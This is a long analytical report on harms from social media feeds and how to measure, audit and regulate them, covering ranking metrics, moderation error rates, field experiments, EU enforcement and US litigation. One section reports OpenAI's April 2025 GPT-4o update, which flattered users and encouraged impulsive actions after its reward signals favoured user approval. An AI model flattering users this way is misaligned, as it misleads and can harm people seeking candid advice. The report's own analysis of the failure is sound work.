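Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" metric, which favoured long comments, failed on the model condition because the company had not anticipated how people would respond to it. The fault was in the scoring stage of the pipeline, where the company gave a high weight to long comments, which were a sign of quarrels as well as of healthy conversation. The case also counts against Li and Gao's remedy, since a post written to start a fight would easily pass a test based on replies.

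YouTube Kids failed on observability, because young children may not flag a disturbing video or stop watching it. Predicting watch time more accurately would not have helped, since the log did not show which videos were disturbing. The company eventually introduced a list of approved creators, which filtered videos at the candidate stage and so did not depend on young children to report anything. Such a list also excludes harmless videos by people who are not on it.

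The skewed delivery of job and housing advertisements on Facebook was a failure of the goal condition, because the system was optimized for likely clicks while the law also required equal treatment. Suppose an employer pays to show a job advertisement to 1,000 people from a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model predicts a 3 percent chance of a click for every man and 2 percent for every woman. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, sorting by them gives all 1,000 places to men, although women would have made 40 percent of the clicks if everyone had seen the advertisement. On Facebook, competition between advertisers' bids also contributed to the skew.

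### Creators adapt to the ranking

The toy model treats the supply of posts as fixed, but people also change what they post in response to the ranking. When X published its code in January 2026, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) advised readers who wanted more reach to write posts that invite replies and to be "slightly contrarian". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had pointed out the risk of such gaming when the first version of the code came out.

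Mick, a user who read X's late-2026 code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X has responded by labelling posts that push people to reply and writing a rule that gives those posts no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active.

The pressure also affects people who don't want to mislead anyone. Some of the health professionals Brenck (2025) interviewed for *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram* said that the platform's incentives sometimes pushed them to oversimplify. This evidence comes from a handful of people in a study with ten participants, but it suggests that these incentives can cause harm that removing bad posts would not prevent, since an oversimplified video about depression may not break any rule.

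### Moderation as a classifier

Platforms try to remove harmful posts, but they receive so many that a learned classifier has to make most of the first decisions. The classifier can leave up a post that breaks the rules or take down one that doesn't. In an illustrative case, a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which one in 1,000 breaks the rules. On a strict setting, the classifier catches 95 percent of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 1 percent of those that don't. On a lenient setting, it catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

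| Posts per day | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, removed | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Harmful, missed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless, removed | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 91 percent | 56 percent |

The strict setting classifies about 99 percent of posts correctly, but nine out of ten of its removals are mistakes because harmless posts are so much more common than harmful ones. The lenient setting wrongly removes about 900,000 fewer posts a day but leaves up 15,000 more harmful ones. People could check flagged posts before removal, but the strict setting would require nearly 2,300 reviewers every day, each checking one post a minute, or 480 a shift.

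The counts also don't measure harm. A missed post matters less if ten people see it than if ten million do, and the ranking affects how many see it. If the ranking favors provocative posts, the harmful posts that the classifier misses may get more views than an average post. Wrongly removing a post can also be serious, for instance if it was a plea for help that used the same words as a post encouraging suicide.

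Brenck describes a scenario, based on other research, in which filters that rely on keywords and previously flagged material let through new harmful posts with euphemisms, emojis or unusual spellings. A general classifier may also fail to recognise bad medical advice. Brenck gives no measured error rates.

Wrongful removals are even harder for outsiders to count. X's 2025 code contains filters for posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of "spam" in the release and no way to check how often the filters remove legitimate posts. They warn against trusting a label's name, citing Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC and the *New York Times*.

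### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A chat service writes its answers instead of choosing among existing posts, but its developers also have to decide what counts as a good result. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable, a behaviour usually called sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

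In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a feed shape the ranking. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each seemingly beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

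This example shows how this can happen, using invented numbers because OpenAI has not published the weights it gives each signal. Suppose a user describes a plan to resign in anger. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each answer's total is its main score plus its weighted user rating. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. If the weight is 0.6 and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.04.

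The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the good test results. The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied on users' approval, which excessive agreement can win. OpenAI later said that it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

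OpenAI was able to return to the earlier model in about a day, but few recommendation feeds have such a clear fallback. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. The company also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### What STPA finds on a platform

Each of these accounts came after the event, while STPA is supposed to find such hazards beforehand. Two master's theses at Delft University of Technology have tried it on social media. Tran (2025), in *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, interviewed 12 female university students in Vietnam and named three losses: time, the ability to concentrate, and an identity that hardens around an online persona. The analysis produced 17 unsafe control actions, each with a matching constraint.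 Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| App | Sends notifications to people who are not using TikTok | Avoid notifications that are not essential |
| App | Lets users dismiss their own screen-time limit and carry on | Do not allow users to bypass the limit |
| Recommender | Keeps showing closely matched videos when a session is already too long | Reduce the matching |
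| Development team | Uses engagement figures to decide which data the recommender receives | Do not rely on engagement alone |

Tran traces the first 15 actions, which concern the software, to the last two, which concern the developers' reliance on engagement figures. Tran then traces those two to the company's leadership and its income from advertising and sales. But the evidence about TikTok itself is thin. Tran inferred the structure of its safety team from job advertisements, and acknowledges that the thesis does not prove the losses empirically.

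Brenck's analysis of Instagram in Brazil starts from one loss, a decline in users' mental well-being after repeated exposure to misleading or distressing posts. The hazards it identifies include people diagnosing or treating themselves without professional advice, and the ranking spreading posts that attract engagement regardless of accuracy. The diagram of who controls whom also shows a gap outside the software, the lack of a direct line of instruction or feedback between Instagram and Brazil's health authorities.

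Some of the resulting constraints are too broad to use without changes. One would forbid the algorithm from promoting content that no reliable health source has verified. Taken literally, this would block the promotion of fake cures, but also of a person's honest account of living with depression.

The method is hardest to apply at its first step, listing the losses to prevent. Analysts can include fairness or reputation, as *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring the ethics of AI systems, does, but they still have to say when a loss has occurred. As Tran points out, one or two sessions on TikTok may do no harm, the damage may begin unnoticed at some later session, and later still it may become hard to undo. Nobody knows at which session the damage begins or becomes hard to undo. The usual search for causes also fitted badly, because three of its four categories mainly cover failures in sensors,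 commands and physical equipment, and here the equipment was working as intended.

Rismani and colleagues have written a guideline for adapting STPA to AI after trying it on three case studies, but a guideline cannot supply a medical threshold for when TikTok use counts as an accident. Tran considers asking experts to set one. Since no agreed threshold exists, the thesis instead treats every impulsive use of TikTok as an incident to prevent. This makes incidents easy to count, but it also includes a very large number of brief uses, such as a student watching two funny videos at a bus stop, most of which may do no harm beyond the lost time.

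## What field experiments on social media feeds found

Researchers have used randomised experiments to measure how different feeds affect real users. Users are assigned to feeds at random, so the groups start out alike, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the feed.

The order of posts alone changes what people pay attention to. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page, with the same ten posts in different positions. When a post moved from the top to the lower half, the odds that someone would pick it fell by about 40 percent, though few participants thought position had influenced them. Position did not change how trustworthy or well made they found the post.

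To learn how months of a different feed affect someone, researchers have to change the feed that person actually uses, because screenshots cannot show this. Several teams now do so without the social media company's help. Some use a browser extension, a small program that intercepts the posts a site sends and rearranges them before the user sees them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) were the first to directly compare several alternative ranking algorithms on several platforms. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of five new rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. Their browser extension ran on the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The server took the same half second to return every feed, including the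 control group's, so that speed could not affect the comparison.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or warmth towards supporters of one's own party combined with dislike of the other party's supporters. Participants rated both groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. An index combined these answers and was measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ.

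| Ranker | What it changed | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
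| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the ranker had no effect. The experience index is based on questions such as whether the user had recently made a meaningful connection on the platform or seen something "bad for the world". A negative figure means a worse experience.

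Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap between the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues compare the change to reversing two and a half years of that trend.

The result is less certain than the comparison suggests. The thermometer change alone is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The change in the index is, but the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. Also, about half of the fall came from people feeling less warmly towards their own side. All five estimates point the same way, which is encouraging, but they share one control group, so an unlucky draw for that group would have shifted all five together.

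Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 percent) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11 percent), but 0.32 more on X (about 11 percent). These small changes are sizeable percentages because the average participant had the three sites open on a desktop for less than nine minutes a day in total. The team cannot explain the pattern. The experiment's overall figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers combined, so they may be a poor guide to the other three. Diverse Approval, for example, reduced time on X by half a minute, although the overall figure rose. The experiment does not show that healthier feeds generally hold people's attention, though some evidently can.

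Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD overall. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of this decline, perhaps because both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but also worsened users' experience the most. Moving toxic posts down and bridging posts up reduced polarisation nearly as much without clearly worsening users' experience.

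### Why the experiments disagree

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) had already tested a narrower change on X. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer such posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Stray and colleagues describe their own result of 1.5 degrees as similar, but it includes cooling towards one's own party, which the earlier figures do not.

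Meta and outside academics had found no such effects on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) covers users whom the researchers moved to a chronological feed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied the effect of showing people less from sources that shared their politics. A third experiment reduced reshared posts. None of the three changes altered political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

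Much of the difference probably comes from what each team changed. A chronological feed changes several things at once. On Facebook it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and those effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues specifically targeted hostile posts and cut people's exposure to them by 91 percent. Removing like-minded sources is less precise, since a source that shares someone's politics may be civil and an opposing one may be hostile. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own announcement, also attributes the contrast with Meta's results to the different algorithms.

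The effect of a feed algorithm may also depend on which feed users start with. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off.

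If something similar had happened on Facebook, Meta's researchers could have removed the ranking and found no effect because its earlier influence remained. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from those who keep the default. If the first explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor safe state, because switching to it stops the ranking but keeps the network of accounts that the ranking helped to build.

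A chronological feed is not the same treatment on every platform. William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. They gave 2,000 partisan users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved down very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 percent more moral outrage than the chronological one. It also contained 57 percent more political posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). On Meta's platforms, by contrast, the chronological feed showed people more politics.

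The one-week experiment found a larger change than the one that lasted months, so the amount of exposure is a more likely reason for the difference than the length of the experiments. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues averaged 44 minutes a day on X in their browsers, about five times as long as participants in the study by Stray and colleagues spent on all three sites. Nobody checked whether the one-week effect lasted, whereas Stray and colleagues ran their final survey after three to four months of altered feeds.

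Whether an experiment finds an effect can also depend on which outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in policy views but none in affective polarisation. On Bluesky, the engagement feed made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. According to a summary of the paper on that experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, users' own hostility did not rise significantly either.

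Users' enjoyment is a separate outcome, and they can approve of a feed that leaves them less well informed. After the election, Bluesky users liked the platform more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 people read feeds of three posts. Personalised engagement ranking left them with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of any method tested, yet they rated its posts as more insightful.

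### Evidence on mental health

There is little randomised evidence on mental health, and the best of it does not test feed ranking. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 election. About a quarter stayed off for six weeks, and the rest, the control group, stayed off for one. Surveys asked how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Relative to the control group, six weeks off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations. Six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the study's many outcomes.

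For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mostly compares Instagram with whatever replaced it. It cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of the photographs, the messages or the habit of checking a phone.

The ranking experiments measured mental health only briefly. Stray and colleagues asked five questions about mood, energy, sleep and interest in daily life, and found a change of −0.003 SD (margin of error about ±0.037). Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by about 4) while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.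 None of these experiments measured self-harm, eating disorders or diagnosed depression, which are among the most serious harms people attribute to feeds.

### Small averages and vulnerable minorities

A small average effect can still matter when a service has very many users. Suppose that emotional state follows a bell curve and that anyone more than two standard deviations below the average, or 2.28 percent of people, is in serious distress. If everyone's state improved by 0.06 standard deviations, the share would fall to 1.97 percent, which would mean about 300,000 fewer people in serious distress on a service with 100 million users. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that everyone improves by the same amount.

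The same arithmetic works less well for polarisation. Disliking the other party is not a harm like an injury or an illness, and researchers disagree about whether it leads to violence or weakens support for democracy. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence. Multiplying 1.5 degrees by millions of users does not show how many harms were prevented, because there is no established link between warmer feelings and fewer injuries.

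Changing the feed for everyone could also have a different effect from changing it for a few scattered users. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that an intervention's effects can spread through social ties to people who did not receive it. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further, because calmer users would share calmer posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible but untested, and Facebook's 2018 change to favour long comments backfired.

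Averages can also hide harm to a few people, as in the earlier example of hospital admissions. If a feed lowered well-being by half a standard deviation (SD) in 5 percent of users and had no effect on everyone else, the average would fall by 0.025 SD, which is within the margin of error of the well-being result above.

Some results suggest that effects differ between groups of users. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs testing in a new study. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, scores on a news quiz barely changed on average, but they fell by 0.15 SD among participants who did not lean Democratic. That was one of two dozen subgroup comparisons and may be due to chance. Splits by age, sex or party can also miss the people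 most at risk. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may have little in common with the rest of their age group, and researchers have to ask about the illness to identify them.

### Children and phones

These results are weak evidence of how feeds affect children. Stray and colleagues recruited adults who said that at least 30 percent of their social media use was on a desktop computer. Fewer than 4 percent of the more than 250,000 people who began the screening survey ended up in the sample. The extension could not alter anyone's phone feed. It also did not move videos and photos without text, because the rankers scored posts by their text. A 13-year-old watching short videos on a phone differs from these participants in age, device and type of content.

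The deactivation study covered phones and Instagram, but only among adults, and less than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed it. People in a crisis may be less likely than others to sign up for a research project. The adult experiments show that changing a feed's ranking can change how people feel, which is a reason to take the hazard seriously for younger users. However, they did not measure the size of the effect on children, and the lack of a measurable effect on adults' well-being is not evidence that a feed is safe for children.

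Researchers could test a protective change on children, such as showing them fewer closely matched diet videos, with the consent of the children and their parents. Showing them more dangerous posts would be unethical. A desktop browser extension cannot change the feed in a phone app, so the company that runs the feed would probably have to take part.

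## Risk assessment, audits and liability for online platforms

Companies hold most of the evidence about how their feeds affect people, and European Union law requires the largest ones to examine it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The act can also apply to chat services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

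### Who does what under the DSA

Four articles of the law set up a cycle that repeats every year.

| Article | Duty | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them | The platform |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | The platform |
| 37 | Audit the platform's compliance | An outside firm that the platform hires and pays |
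| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | The platform, while a national regulator approves the researchers |

A systemic risk is a harm that the design or use of a service can cause on a large scale. The law's list includes the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, distorted elections and serious harm to physical or mental wellbeing.

The platform does the most important parts of the risk assessment itself. It describes each risk, grades its likelihood and severity, chooses the safeguards and grades the risk that remains. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, expected the hired auditors to check mainly whether a risk assessment existed rather than whether it was valid. They warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses audits to legitimise what it already does.

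Independent researchers have no client to please, but they see little of the system unless the company gives them data. The Commission has had to enforce companies' duty to provide it. *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (Daher, 2026) reports that the Commission accused TikTok in October 2025 of restricting researchers' access to public data and fined X €120 million that December. X's breaches also included restricting this access.

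TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 illustrates how much freedom a platform has when it rates its own risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the assessment treats "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for similar videos that break no rule but may affect wellbeing when watched repeatedly. TikTok grouped this risk with extended use and social comparison, and gave the whole category a single set of ratings. It rated the severity medium-high and the probability "likely", which made the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader cannot tell from these ratings how likely a child or an adult is to see a long run of sad videos.

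TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on such themes. The company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that stay up, so the removal figures are not evidence that it works.

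### Testing one risk with a scenario

Meßmer and Degeling propose breaking each broad risk into scenarios small enough to test. Whether TikTok damages its users' mental health is too large a question for an audit. A scenario names the person affected, what makes them vulnerable, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. One of theirs concerns a young adult in a personal crisis. An audit based on that scenario might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

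| Part of the audit | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected person | A 21-year-old going through a painful break-up |
| Exposure | Long runs of permitted videos about loneliness and despair |
| Part of the system | The main feed's use of viewing time to predict interest |
| Hypothesis | Lingering on sad videos fills the feed with them, and pressing "not interested" does not reverse this |
| Pass criterion | In fewer than 1 percent of accounts do sad videos exceed 15 of the 100 shown after the user presses "not interested" ten times |

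The auditors could test the hypothesis with simulated accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. A program registers accounts as 21-year-olds, watches every sad video to the end and swipes past the others after two seconds. Matched accounts watch every video for the same length of time, whatever its subject. People who do not know which account saw which video label the videos. If the first group's feeds fill with sad videos and the second group's do not, the longer viewing is the likely cause. Finally, the program presses "not interested" on ten sad videos and records the next 100 recommendations.

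The pass criterion determines how many accounts the auditors need. Suppose they run 20 and none exceeds the limit. Even if 10 percent of such accounts would fail in the long run, all 20 would pass about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, they need enough clean accounts, n, to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires at least 299 accounts, with no failures among them. Even then the result applies only to accounts that behave like the program. A person in distress might watch some sad videos five times and leave others halfway through.

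Donated data can fill part of this gap. EU users have a right to a copy of their personal data, so volunteers can give auditors their viewing histories, which may cover months of real use. But volunteers may differ from other users, and a history does not show what the feed would have contained if the user had behaved differently. Auditors can combine donated data with simulated accounts by programming the accounts to use realistic viewing times from the histories.

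Both methods measure exposure rather than illness. The limit of 15 videos is a judgement, because nobody has established a safe number. Tran likewise found no agreed point at which TikTok use becomes harmful. If the platform sets the limit alone, it can choose one it already meets. Meßmer and Degeling would therefore involve affected users, independent researchers and the platform's own engineers. They also note that moderation can hide encouraging videos by people with a mental illness. A careful audit would add a second scenario for those creators, so the platform could not pass the first test by suppressing the whole subject.

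### The Commission's findings in 2026

In 2026 the Commission published three preliminary findings about how TikTok and Meta design their services to hold attention. Before the Commission decides whether to declare a breach, the company may inspect the evidence and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion. If it does declare a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and 6 percent of that is about $11 billion.

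The finding of 6 February concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new videos rewards users, feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also criticised the screen-time tools because users can easily dismiss them, a flaw that Tran had also identified using STPA. It proposed disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

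On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time limits even where they are on by default, and the parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, and a recommender that relies less on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the legal basis "contestable" and treats the finding as mainly strategic and symbolic.

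The evidence for these two findings came from the companies' internal documents, a review of scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The randomised experiments on feeds are of little use here, because they changed which posts people saw but kept the endless scroll. But under Article 34, a company can be in breach just by failing to assess a risk properly, so the Commission does not need to prove that a feature made a particular person ill.

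The third finding, on 6 November, concerned the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of video brings more of the same, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok's system treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), investigators examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while.

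The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would help a person who lingers on upsetting videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for someone with an eating disorder who searches for extreme diets and likes every result, because their explicit preference is part of the hazard.

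A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", Bot Mutiny reports. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot design around them. Independent researchers therefore cannot repeat the tests, and outsiders will find it hard to judge between the two sides. The Commission has also cited TikTok's own risk assessments, which had identified some of the same problems.

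As of early November the Commission had not made a final decision on either TikTok finding. According to Stokel-Walker, Isola had predicted in February that the first case would take time, because the process after earlier findings had lasted a year or more. Such cases can end without a fine. In 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app that rewarded people for using it, and the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April. By 5 August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently, according to EU Reporter's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). But giving up a new programme is much easier than redesigning the main feed. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see.

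### The Los Angeles verdict

In American courts, by contrast, an injured person sues the platform and a jury decides what caused the injury. On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, identified as Kaley or KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A verdict in a separate New Mexico case came the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

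The jurors found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This standard allows for other causes, such as family trouble or an earlier illness, and a civil jury needs only to find its conclusion more likely than not. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can tie it to one app alone. That complexity makes it harder to determine how much each cause contributed, but it does not rule out a contribution from the app. The verdict concerns one person's history and does not establish how often Instagram or YouTube harms children in general.

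Meta and YouTube asked the judge to order a new trial or rule in their favour despite the verdict, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused on 9 June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, leaving its arguments for later filings. YouTube was also appealing by mid-July, according to 1290 WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

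The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth but does not bind the juries that hear them. A $6 million award matters little to Meta or Google, but a thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion. A company facing many such awards may prefer to settle, and settlements produce no public finding about which features caused the harm. TikTok has since settled a case in Alabama, though Martin reports that Commission officials thought the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own findings.

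### Design and speech

The main legal objection to these cases is that a claim about design is really a claim about speech. On this view, an endless scroll would not be addictive without the content it shows. If the scroll does harm only because of the videos in it, then penalizing the scroll also penalizes showing the videos, and a cautious company will respond by hiding lawful posts about depression or dieting, including helpful ones. This objection has a basis in US law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post, and the First Amendment protects a publisher's own choices.

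The usual approach separates the company's conduct from its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a fatal high-speed car crash and argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed had encouraged fast driving. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing or monitoring what users posted. A similar test works for many feed features. For example, a rule that turns off autoplay or stops notifications to children at night would apply in the same way whatever the videos were about.

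Ranking is harder to separate from speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a platform is engaged in expression when it arranges a feed by its own standards for content, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to what users do. A feed driven by viewing time resembles the second kind, which weakens the objection that regulating it restricts speech. The objection is also weaker against a rule that bans the use of viewing time than against one that limits sad videos, because the first applies to every subject and doesn't require anyone to decide which videos are sad. Commission officials insist that the November case is not about removing content. European law also counts damage to free expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that suppressed every post about depression could also breach Article 34.

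### Controls inside the company

Regulators and juries usually examine a design after millions of people have used it. Engineers can stop a harmful change earlier if the company gives them the measurements and authority to do so. Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent posts, and users saw less problematic content once Facebook reversed it, according to Meßmer and Degeling. A company that measured only the number of reactions would have had no reason to reverse the change.

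A guardrail metric is a measurement that must not get worse by more than a set amount, however much a change improves the main target. Suppose a new ranking raises watch time by 1 percent, and the guardrail metric is teenagers' use after midnight, which may rise by at most 1 percent. In an A/B test, this use rises by 0.4 percent with a margin of error of 1.2 points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to +1.6 percent.

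The decision depends on the burden of proof. If engineers block a change only when the test shows harm, they will release this one, because the range includes zero. They will hold it back if the test must first rule out a rise above 1 percent. The second rule suits a safety constraint better, since under the first a company can pass simply by running a test too small to detect anything. But with the same estimate, the engineers would need slightly more than four times as many users to bring the top of the range below 1 percent.

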